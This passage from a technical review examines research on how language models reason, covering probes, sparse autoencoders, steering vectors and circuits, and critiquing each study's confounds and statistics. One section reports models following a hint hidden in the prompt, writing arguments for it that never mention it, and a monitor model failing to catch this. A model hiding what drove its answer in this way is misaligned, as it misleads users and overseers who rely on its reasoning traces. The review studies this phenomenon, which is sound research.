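The selection formula supports this distinction. Mono scored 6.0% on the functions that change the length and used derivation in 48% of traces, so its average success rate with derivation was at most 6.0 / 0.48 = 12.5%. At that rate, using derivation in 92% of traces would raise accuracy to about 11.5%. Mixed reached 25.2%, so more than half of the gain must have another source, unless Mono happened to enumerate on problems where derivation would have been unusually easy. Most likely, Mixed was also better at derivation. On these figures, improvement at derivation contributed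 at least as much as selecting it more often, although Pang and Wang present the restored strategy as the key to the repair.

### Training a choice for each problem

*Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (GPSO; Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's choice of strategy directly, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning affects it only indirectly. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts under each of four instructions: solve it directly, reflect and verify, explore several solutions, or choose its own approach. Training then uses only the attempts under the most successful instruction, with ties going to the one that produced the shortest correct trace. GPSO hides the instruction from the model during the update so that the model learns to take that approach without being told.

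GPSO raised the average accuracy of four reasoning models on mathematics and science questions by 0.8 to 3.2 points. Qwen3-8B, which was already the strongest, gained the least.

Selection may account for only a small part of these gains. In further tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GPSO raised average accuracy on three of the benchmarks from 43.2% to 46.3%. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model added back, accuracy was 43.9% with the selection step and 43.1% without it. Dropping the penalty therefore added 2.4 points, while selecting the best instruction added 0.8, less than the 3.3 points that one question is worth in the 30-question AIME competitions. Eight attempts are also few for comparing four instructions, so one will often look best by luck.

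### Small models and visible strategies

Most models in the selection experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Chen, Li and Zou tested a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, and found that it mostly used the approaches that had worked best for the model it was built from. But they used one question per task and could not measure QwQ's success rate with each approach.

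The choice of model can also determine whether training's effect on strategies is observable. Pang and Wang tried two other models before choosing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27.1% on the original kind of problem after training, too low for a study of strategies. Qwen3-4B reached 97.8% after only 20 training steps, which left little for training to change. They did not report whether either model also fell back on enumeration when the problems were harder.

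Researchers built the main tasks so that a reader could tell the strategies apart. Strategies are harder to distinguish in ordinary mathematics, and the effects there are smaller. Without further training, Mixed averaged 39.8% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 35.9% for Mono and 35.1% for the original model. Mixed did better than Mono on five of the sets, though several were small, and slightly worse on MATH500, where its errors included losing track partway through a long division.

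The selection formula assumes that each attempt uses one strategy from a known list. But models often alternate between strategies within a trace and use one to check another, as in the example of counting the binary digits of 66666. A higher success rate could then come from combining strategies better. The formula would count this as neither selection nor improvement unless the researcher had listed that combination as a separate strategy.

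## Reading templates from activations

The studies so far label strategies and step types in the text a model wrote. Researchers can also look for a template in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They still need labels to know which examples should contain the template, and they have to rule out other differences between the examples that could produce the same pattern in the activations.

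### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of numbers for one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant, then

score = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability of the label = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. With three or more labels, the probe has a set of weights for each one and chooses the label with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's weights and constant, not the language model.

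A layer in a language model produces thousands of numbers for each token. A probe with that many weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so researchers have to measure its accuracy on examples it did not train on.

A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but that information may be about something else that varies with the label (a confound). For example, if every deduction problem has four answer options and every abduction problem has two, a probe can succeed by detecting the number of options. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the model may represent the type of reasoning in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

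Even when the activations do contain information about the label, the model may not use it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma-2-9B on a task in which it had to supply the next closing bracket in a sequence. A probe predicted the number of open brackets from the model's activations with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right.

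The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasoning traces state the number of open brackets at each step and the probe may only have recovered that number from the text. The number also does not determine the answer. Two brackets are open after both "[ {" and "{ [", but the next closing bracket is "}" in the first case and "]" in the second.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

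*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation.

The researchers used 250 deduction, 250 induction and 250 abduction problems, with each kind taken from a different dataset. The deduction problems were logic questions from LogiQA 2.0 and the induction problems were science questions from ARC-Challenge, both with four answer options. The abduction problems came from αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. The researchers switched off the model's long reasoning and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything.

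The probe's accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A second probe, trained to predict the dataset, also reached 100%. Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so the two probes had the same task with different label names. A probe could also separate the logic questions from the science questions almost perfectly, so the number of options was not the only clue.

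Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They used a regression to predict the activations from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted these predictions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% by chance. They concluded that format explains the whole separation and that no representation specific to reasoning remains.

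This conclusion does not follow. Suppose one number in the activations signals deduction perfectly, with a value of 10 for every deduction problem and 0 for all others. Since every deduction problem comes from LogiQA, the regression can predict close to 10 for LogiQA problems and close to 0 for the rest. Subtracting these predictions leaves almost nothing for the probe to find. The same would happen if the number signaled LogiQA's vocabulary instead. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to about chance whether or not the model represents deduction.

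Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the dataset's identity may also remove real signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, which would preserve more of the signal but leave the differences in vocabulary and subject between datasets. The experiment is good evidence that 100% accuracy means little when each label has its own dataset, but not that the model lacks separate representations of the three kinds of reasoning.

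Their other tests are also inconclusive. They compared each written solution with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended kind for 42.5% of solutions. They call this only marginally better than chance and infer that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But with a sample of this size, chance would rarely produce more than about 37%, so there is some association between the solutions and the intended kind of reasoning. It may come from the subject of the problems rather than from how the model reasoned.

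They also used steering vectors, which change activations while a model runs, on at most 15 problems that the model had got wrong. Pushing the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of the answers, while random directions corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286. The difference is not significant, but a test on 15 problems could reliably detect only a large effect.

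### A design that separates reasoning from format

A better experiment would include several kinds of reasoning within one dataset and one format. The same few facts can supply problems of all three kinds:

| Kind of reasoning | Information given | Conclusion to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every book in the annexe has a red label. This book is from the annexe. | This book has a red label. |
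| Induction | Forty books from the annexe all have red labels. | Every book in the annexe has a red label. |
| Abduction | Every book in the annexe has a red label. This book has a red label. | This book is from the annexe. |

Researchers could write such sets on many subjects and give each kind of problem the same mix of lengths and numbers of options. They could then train the probe on some subjects and formats and test it on others. A probe that had learnt to recognise four options, or words about libraries, would fail this test. Sahoo and colleagues propose probing for subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA, which would be a step in this direction.

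This design still labels the problem rather than the model's reasoning. A model might solve the abduction problem by eliminating the other options, which would make "abduction" the wrong label. A better design would compare different approaches to the same problem. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* came close to this when it asked models for a different approach and found that most of the activations moved to another cluster. But the request also changed the prompt, so the activations could partly reflect the request's wording.

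### Derivation or enumeration

Pang and Wang trained a probe to predict which strategy a trace would use, taking their labels from the traces of Mono and Mixed, the two models they had trained to run functions backwards. On harder problems, Mono often fell back on enumeration (guessing whole strings), while Mixed mostly kept to derivation.

They took activations from layer 21 of 28 at seven points, from the start of the trace to 1,500 tokens in. Because one strategy was often much more common than the other, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on derivation traces and its accuracy on enumeration traces. A probe that always predicts the more common strategy scores 50%.

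All the problems have the same prompt format, but the function could be a confound. Suppose a model uses derivation in 90% of traces for function A and enumeration in 90% of traces for function B. A probe that only identifies the function can predict derivation for A and enumeration for B and be right 90% of the time, even though it cannot distinguish the two templates in traces on the same function.

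To measure this shortcut, Pang and Wang shuffled the strategy labels among traces with the same function and test set. In the example, A would still have 90% derivation labels after shuffling, so a probe that detects only the function would score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. A probe that scores better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones (the null condition) must be detecting something that distinguishes traces within the same function and test set.

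| How the labels are shuffled | Frequencies that stay fixed | Balanced accuracy at the start of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Among all traces | Overall | 50% |
| Within each test set | For each test set | 65% |
| Within each function and test set | For each function on each test set | 76% |

A probe with 75% accuracy would do no better here than one that had learnt only how often each function goes with each strategy, even though 75% is well above the usual 50% baseline.

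For Mono, the probe beat the strictest null condition at the start of the trace (p < 0.001), before the model had written anything about the function. For Mixed, it did so only after the part of the trace that analyses the function. Later in the trace, the probes did about equally well for both models, which is less surprising because by then the models are carrying out their strategies in the text.

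Pang and Wang show the advantage in a chart but give no figures for it, so its size is less clear than its timing. For Mixed, the null condition is at 76%, so the advantage cannot exceed 24 percentage points. For Mono, the p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the advantage could still be small.

Pang and Wang suggest that Mono may start a problem with a strategy already selected, whereas Mixed may use more of the problem's details before selecting one. The probe can't establish this, because a model processes the whole prompt, including the function's code, before it writes the first token of its trace. A strategy that is detectable at that point could still be a response to the problem.

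Differences in problem difficulty could also explain some of Mono's result. In one test set, the strings ranged from six to ten digits. If Mono guesses more often on longer strings, a probe could predict its strategy from string length, and shuffling within each function would not remove this correlation. Shuffling only among problems with the same string length and number of required solutions would remove it. The late result for Mixed is uncertain because Mixed used enumeration in only about 8% of its traces on the functions that change a string's length, and with so few examples a probe may miss a signal that is there.

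Despite these doubts, this is better evidence of a strategy in the activations than the probe trained on three datasets, because the labels describe what the model went on to do, and both strategies occur within the same format and often with the same function.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its labels ask for. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, by rewriting each activation as a combination of features. One part of this network, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Another part, the decoder, has a direction d for each feature and tries to rebuild the activation:

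x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and, in the common version, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then try to work out what a feature represents by looking at the text on which it is active. For example, some features are active mainly on computer code.

To find features for reasoning, researchers often compare reasoning traces with other text and select the features that differ most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable such features are. They used six open models and two collections of traces, one consisting of difficult mathematics problems. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages.

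They took each feature's highest value in each 64-token passage, then divided the difference between its averages for reasoning and non-reasoning passages by the standard deviation. For each combination of model, layer and collection, the 100 features with the largest standardized differences became the candidates. This selection has the same kind of confound as the probe for deduction, because mathematical traces differ from web pages in subject and vocabulary as well as in reasoning.

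Ma and colleagues required a genuine reasoning feature to satisfy three conditions. It should be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive when other text merely contains phrases common in reasoning, and stay active when someone rewords reasoning without changing its logic. The selection had tested only the first condition.

They tested the second by inserting a few of a feature's most activating words or short phrases into ordinary text. A feature that detects the word "wait" should respond even if the text is a recipe. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and collection, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. The paper's main table covers 14 of these combinations, with 1,400 candidates in total:

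| Response to the inserted words | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large | 44% |
| Medium | 12% |
| Small | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

These categories are based on the strongest response across several ways of inserting the words, so chance may explain some of the small responses, though it is less likely to explain the large ones.

Ma and colleagues then gave 248 of the remaining features to Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro, which proposed what each feature might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that raised the feature above half of its highest value on the original traces. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning trace that kept the meaning but lowered the feature to less than 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

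None of the 248 features counted as genuine. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". Lee and colleagues used sentence openings to define their step types, so a feature could match those types well and still detect only the opening words.

A score of zero out of 248 is less conclusive than it sounds. A few deliberately written counterexamples do not show how often a feature goes wrong on ordinary text, and a feature that they can trigger may still be a fairly good detector of reasoning. Gemini also made the final classification, and a passage that it wrote as "non-reasoning" but opened with "Let's break down" could contain some reasoning. Running the same test on features with a well-established meaning would show how many of those pass.

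Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might favour a phrase over the reasoning that goes with it. In their simplified model, the penalty reduces every feature value by a fixed amount and sets values below that amount to zero. Suppose the amount is 0.2. A cue such as "wait", with a strength of 1 in a single direction, keeps a value of 0.8. A component that varies with the wording and order of steps might have the same total strength but be spread evenly over 100 directions. Its typical strength in each direction is then 1/√100 = 0.1, so the penalty removes nearly all of it.

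The calculation assumes an ideal set of directions and does not describe how real sparse autoencoders learn, but it suggests why single features could fail the tests even if the model represents reasoning. The representation might be spread over many features, and Ma and colleagues say their results do not rule this out.

### Arguments for a hinted answer

Activations can also contain information about an answer's origin that the trace leaves out. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026), three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct.

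Suppose a model answers A without a hint. If it switches to B when the hint points to B, Mirtaheri and Belkin call its reasoning motivated. If the hint points to A and the model answers A, they call the reasoning aligned, because the model would have given that answer anyway. In both cases the trace may be a sensible-looking argument for the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded traces that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", except when the hint was an earlier answer.

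In one case, Qwen3-8B answered A to a science question. When a tag in the prompt marked B as correct, the model chose B and wrote an argument for it that never mentioned the tag. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read the trace and judged that the tag had not determined the answer, but a probe on Qwen's activations scored the response 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

The study used a nonlinear probe, which can use combinations of activations that a weighted sum would miss, and it usually did better than a linear probe. At the end of the trace, it could identify the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy for the Qwen and Gemma models, against 20–25% by chance. Accuracy was also high when the model had rejected the hint, so the probe was not just detecting the final answer. For Llama, accuracy was lower but still well above chance.

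For Qwen on one set of questions with an expert's hint, accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, close to chance in the middle and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer. But the hint stays in the prompt, and a model can draw on earlier tokens at any point, so low accuracy in the middle does not show that the hint had no influence on the argument.

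The probe could also partly predict motivated reasoning before the model wrote its trace. Its AUC for separating these cases from all others was between 0.65 and 0.82. At the end of the trace, a probe distinguished motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5 nano did, though its advantage was smaller for Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that activations are more reliable than the trace. But the probe had trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-5 nano had only instructions, and a larger model might get more from the same text.

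The correctness of the hint is another possible confound. When a model's answer without a hint is right, an aligned hint points to the right option and a motivated answer follows a wrong one. A probe could therefore separate many of the cases by detecting whether the hinted option fits the question. Comparing only cases with wrong hints would remove this difference. These can still include aligned cases, because a model may choose the same wrong option without the hint.

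The paired answers, rather than the probe, are the best evidence that these arguments are rationalisations. The model argued for B when the hint pointed to B, but chose A when only the hint was changed. Someone labelling the steps of the trace could find inferences, comparisons of options and a conclusion in a normal order, but would miss the hint's effect on the answer. The argument may still have played some part, since the hint could have influenced which reasons the model wrote, and those reasons could have influenced the answer.

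To see whether an answer depends on the written steps, researchers can damage one of them. Ye and colleagues changed a step in a correct trace, removed everything after it, and measured the model's confidence as the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. The result is the percentage of that gap that disappears:

loss of confidence = 100 × (gap with the correct trace − gap with the damaged trace) / |gap with the correct trace|

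On short logic problems about invented creatures, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus", the loss was 84% for DeepSeek-Coder and 21% for Llama 3.1. For Gemma-2-9B it was −52%, meaning the model became more confident in the right answer after the damage. It had answered 99% of these problems correctly, but this accuracy did not show that it could do without the steps.

Some of Gemma's increase may come from the damage itself, since changing "Every" to "No" could push a model towards answering "False", which is sometimes correct. Because the trace is cut short, a small loss could mean either that the model doesn't need the damaged step or that the earlier steps already gave it enough information. The same procedure reduced Gemma's confidence by 61% on arithmetic problems, so a model that can do without its written steps on one task may depend on them on another.

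## Changing activations to switch a template on or off

A probe can find information about a template in a model's activations, but researchers have to change the activations to learn whether the model uses that information. For example, they can add a signal and see whether the model backtracks more often. Several of these studies did not test whether the signal also affects the answers.

### How to make a steering vector

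A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The usual method is the difference of means. Researchers label the passages in a set of traces where the behaviour occurs, average the activations of one layer over those passages, and subtract the average over passages without the behaviour:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

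While the model writes new text, they add a multiple of this vector to its activation h at each token:

new h = h + αv

The behaviour should become more common when α is positive and rarer when it is negative. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, which average (3, 1) where the model backtracks and (1, 2) elsewhere. The vector is the difference, (2, −1). With α = 1, an activation of (0.5, 2) becomes (2.5, 1), which the later layers then use.

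Averaging removes features that vary at random between passages, such as their topics, but keeps any that regularly accompany the behaviour. If most backtracking passages begin with "wait", the vector may represent little more than that word.

Any large change to the activations can disturb a model, so researchers should also test random vectors of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues' attempt to steer between kinds of reasoning failed this test because random vectors corrected nearly as many answers. Vectors for other behaviours are a stricter comparison because they also come from the model's own activations.

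Researchers need to measure accuracy as well as how often a model writes "wait", because a vector could increase that count without changing any answers.

### Turning backtracking up and down

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The models worked on 500 tasks, ranging from mathematical logic to open-ended problems, and GPT-4o labelled their traces. The researchers made vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding outside knowledge.

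For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages and the token just before each one, where the model may be about to change course. From this they subtracted the average for the whole collection, a common substitute for the average over passages without the behaviour when there are no matched examples. They then scaled each vector to the length of an average activation.

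To choose a layer, the researchers estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's prediction of the next token. The effect peaked in the middle layers. They ignored early layers whose activations mainly reflected particular words.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing had similar effects. The results do not include accuracy or a comparison with random directions, so they show that the vectors can change the form of the trace, but not that this improves the answers. More backtracking may not mean more changes of strategy either, since Lee and colleagues found that most backtracking only rechecks a local detail.

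### A backtracking signal in the base model

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet trained further, for example to reason. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the backtracking signal exists before that further training. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

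Both models processed the same traces, which the reasoning model had written, and the researchers made a backtracking vector from each model's activations. They took these from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence, because vectors from this position worked best. They then added each vector to each model:

| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
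|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Two random vectors with thousands of numbers would almost always have a similarity close to 0. Ward and colleagues conclude that training the model to reason gave an existing signal a new use. The signal might represent something like doubt about the previous step, which only the reasoning model responds to by backtracking.

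Their controls are better than the earlier steering experiment's. Random noise, the average activation, amplified activations and vectors for two other step types all had weaker effects than the backtracking vector. Noise alone still made the model write "wait" more often, so the comparison was necessary. When they translated the base model's vector into the model's vocabulary, it did not directly make "wait" or "but" more likely, so its effect must depend on later layers.

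However, Ward and colleagues measured backtracking in these tests by counting "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that reconsidered a step without using those words would score zero. The signal was also present in much of the text where the reasoning model did not backtrack, and sometimes absent where it did. They therefore think the signal is one of several that contribute to backtracking. They studied only one pair of models and did not report whether the extra backtracking improved the answers.

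### A base model guided by a reasoning model

If a base model already contains useful signals, training may mainly teach it when to use them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by steering base models to imitate their reasoning versions. They studied nine such pairs. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, were trained by reinforcement learning, four by supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and one, QwQ, by both methods.

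To find categories of reasoning, the researchers first averaged each reasoning model's activations over each sentence in its traces, then trained sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features, far fewer than usual. Each feature became a category, which a language model named after reading example sentences. They selected lists of 5 to 15 categories. When they retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, about 93% of its features matched between runs. This shows that the categories are stable, but they could still detect phrases instead of kinds of reasoning, as Ma and colleagues found with features from larger autoencoders.

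The researchers then trained a vector for each category. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's traces and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. The autoencoder used the reasoning model's activations to assign each place a category. Training adjusted the vectors, and a small network that sets their strength, until adding the vector for a place's category made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token.

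Finally, they ran both models together as a hybrid. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. Otherwise, the autoencoder selects a category from the reasoning model's activations, the program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model generates the token.

The researchers then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovers:

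share of the gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH500, for example, the base model for ORZ-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and ORZ-32B 95.8%. The hybrid recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or about 60%. The table gives this share for GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH500, and 1,000 other problems from the MATH collection. A negative share means the hybrid did worse than the base model.

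| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

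The four models trained by reinforcement learning average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for supervised fine-tuning, but their results for the four fine-tuned models average about 8%. Including QwQ raises that average to 11%.

The three 32-billion-parameter models are the fairest to compare because they share a base model and reach similar accuracy. On every test, the hybrid recovered much more of the gap for ORZ-32B than for the other two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while learning from another model's traces also changes those abilities.

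Control experiments on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B support part of this conclusion. With these models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing a category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrids less accurate than the base models, so the share of the gap recovered was negative (−28% and −13%). The gains therefore depend on both the trained vectors and the choice between them.

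### What the hybrid leaves unexplained

The average was 76%, but results differed between small and large models. For ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B, the hybrid left 40% to 51% of the gap open on the two MATH tests. Those models may have learnt something that a few vectors cannot reproduce.

The reasoning model also runs beside the base model throughout and guides it. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit and the reasoning model would write the right one, the disagreement makes the hybrid steer at that token. When Venhoff and colleagues steered at random positions instead, the share recovered fell to −8% for ORZ-1.5B and 28% for ORZ-32B.

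They argue that the vectors could not have passed on the answers, because the ORZ hybrids steered only about 5–12% of tokens and had few vectors to choose from. But a choice among 15 categories can carry log₂(15) ≈ 3.9 bits, so fifty choices could carry almost 200 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only about 10. Direct copying is unlikely, because the training did not teach the models a code for answers. However, the reasoning model's choices could still guide the base model towards a particular solution, and the result would look like better timing.

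Some of the gap may not be due to reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7-billion-parameter (71.5%) and 14-billion-parameter (77.3%) versions. The 32-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to be worse at primary-school arithmetic than the smaller ones, so it may have failed to finish its answers properly, and steering could have corrected that.

The low shares for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces may mean that these models learnt new ways of reasoning, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the right vectors. The hybrid had to steer about 23% of tokens for R1-Distill-32B, compared with 12% for ORZ-32B, so the vectors had more differences to reproduce, including differences in wording.

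The experiment therefore supports a large role for selection in reinforcement learning but does not rule out improvement. The model needed both selection and improvement in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments with modular arithmetic.

### Finding and triggering the steps of an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for steps that belong to particular algorithms, unlike backtracking, which can occur in almost any problem. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Nearest-neighbour search always goes to the closest city not yet visited. In one of the study's six-city problems, this gives the route 0, 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 and back to 0, with a length of 195. The method is quick but does not always find the shortest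 route. A brute-force search compares every possible route.

Their method, AlgoTrace, runs traces through Microsoft's Phi-4 and uses K-means to group the activations of individual tokens into 50 clusters. The researchers then read the tokens in each cluster and the text around them. One cluster appeared where the model chose the nearest city, another just before it proposed a new route, and another before it added up distances. A fourth contained mostly total route lengths, but only those the model went on to compare or check, a distinction that the tokens alone would not have revealed.

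The clusters also showed that Phi-4-Reasoning usually started with a nearest-neighbour route and tried to improve it, whereas Phi-4 more often tried brute force or guessed on small problems.

Lippl and colleagues made a cluster's vector using attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They averaged the outputs of 35 heads over all the tokens in the cluster, rather than using a difference of means. They had chosen heads that strongly affected simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite.

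They then added the vectors to Phi-4's activations as it ran. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered model, first with the most effective layer and strength for each vector, then with one layer and strength for all vectors.

| Vector | What the researchers measured | Best setting | Same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow nearest-neighbour search | +56.1% | +0.7% |
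| New route | Number of different routes | +143.9% | +58.4% |
| Distance | Tokens before the first distance calculation | −86.5% | −85.9% |
| Final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% |
| Comparing or checking, first cluster | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% |
| Comparing or checking, second cluster | Number of checking words | +706.5% | −26.1% |

The vectors for new routes, distances and final answers worked at both settings. The nearest-neighbour vector had almost no effect at the common setting, which Lippl and colleagues attribute to that step happening in earlier layers. They describe all the other vectors as reliable at the common setting, but the number of checking words fell. Picking the best of many settings for each vector will exaggerate its effect.

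To test whether the vectors only made certain words more likely, the researchers added each one just before the model's output, where it can raise the probability of words but cannot affect earlier computation. After they subtracted the largest effect this produced, the increase in nearest-neighbour routes was still 33.2%. The result for comparison words is less convincing, because a vector rebuilt from only the 100 words that the original most favoured increased comparison words even more than the original did.

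These tests do not show whether steering led to shorter routes. In the experiment that counted routes, Phi-4 could generate only 500 tokens, which is often too few to finish an answer.

Lippl and colleagues also took vectors from AIME problems and added them to Phi-4's activations while it planned routes. The vectors for solving equations, checking, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning all led to more routes and slightly more use of nearest-neighbour search. The researchers interpret this as transfer between tasks. But it isn't obvious why a vector for solving equations would make the model more likely to choose the nearest city, and four such different vectors may have had similar effects because almost any disturbance would. Adding random vectors of the same length would have tested this.

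### Adding two vectors together

If vectors represent separate steps, adding two of them might make a model perform both. Lippl and colleagues tried this with two simple tasks, naming the last point on a path and naming the point with the higher reward. The combined task gives two paths and asks which end point has the higher reward. For instance, the path B-O-Q-D-A ends at A (reward 65) and C-W-V ends at V (reward 15), so the answer is A.

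In Llama-3-8B, adding the sum of the two vectors worked as well as putting worked examples in the prompt. This is better evidence of a useful effect than the counts of words and routes, because the researchers measured correct answers. The effect was weaker in Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning. After also testing three Qwen models, Lippl and colleagues concluded that the method works in some models but not in others. Adding vectors is therefore not yet a general way to build even a two-step strategy from its steps.

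### A circuit for syllogisms

Researchers can also start with an argument form and look for the circuit, or set of model parts, that carries it out. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the scores it assigned to C, the correct ending, and to B, the middle term that links the premises.

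They used activation patching to find the relevant attention heads. They first ran the model on the intact syllogism, then on a version with the second B changed to a different letter, which breaks the link between the premises. During the second run, they replaced the activations of one part of the model with those from the first run. If this made the model favour C again, that part carried information about the link.

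The circuit works in four stages:

1. Some early heads copy the pattern of the first premise, "All A are B", which favours the wrong ending, B.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the text, where C overtakes B.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the heads in the circuit with averages, which removed their specific information, and the model did worse. When they did the same to all the other heads instead, the model did as well as before. The circuit was therefore necessary and sufficient for the model's performance on syllogisms made of letters.

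With ordinary words, the circuit was still necessary, but sufficient only when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." It could not restore the model's performance on premises such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads, which carry everyday knowledge, also influence the answer.

They found further evidence by changing the subject of the syllogism, which should not affect the choice between the two endings. With letters, the change had no effect on average. With words, it reduced the model's preference for the correct ending by 0.66 on their scale, although the effect varied widely between examples (standard deviation 1.27). This suggests that the influence of content described by Lampinen and colleagues has a source inside the model, but it does not identify every head responsible.

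The circuit also does not cover all syllogisms. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms, using a test that compares two possible endings, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model scored at least 60% on only four forms, none of which contains a negative statement, and even the form about A, B and C reached only 67%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four of these forms, but on most of the others at least one of those two conditions failed.

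A rule that suppresses the repeated term can also favour invalid conclusions. Given "All B are A. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the rule would again favour C, although this conclusion does not follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, and their task did not allow the answer that nothing follows. The circuit may therefore complete a familiar pattern without distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones.

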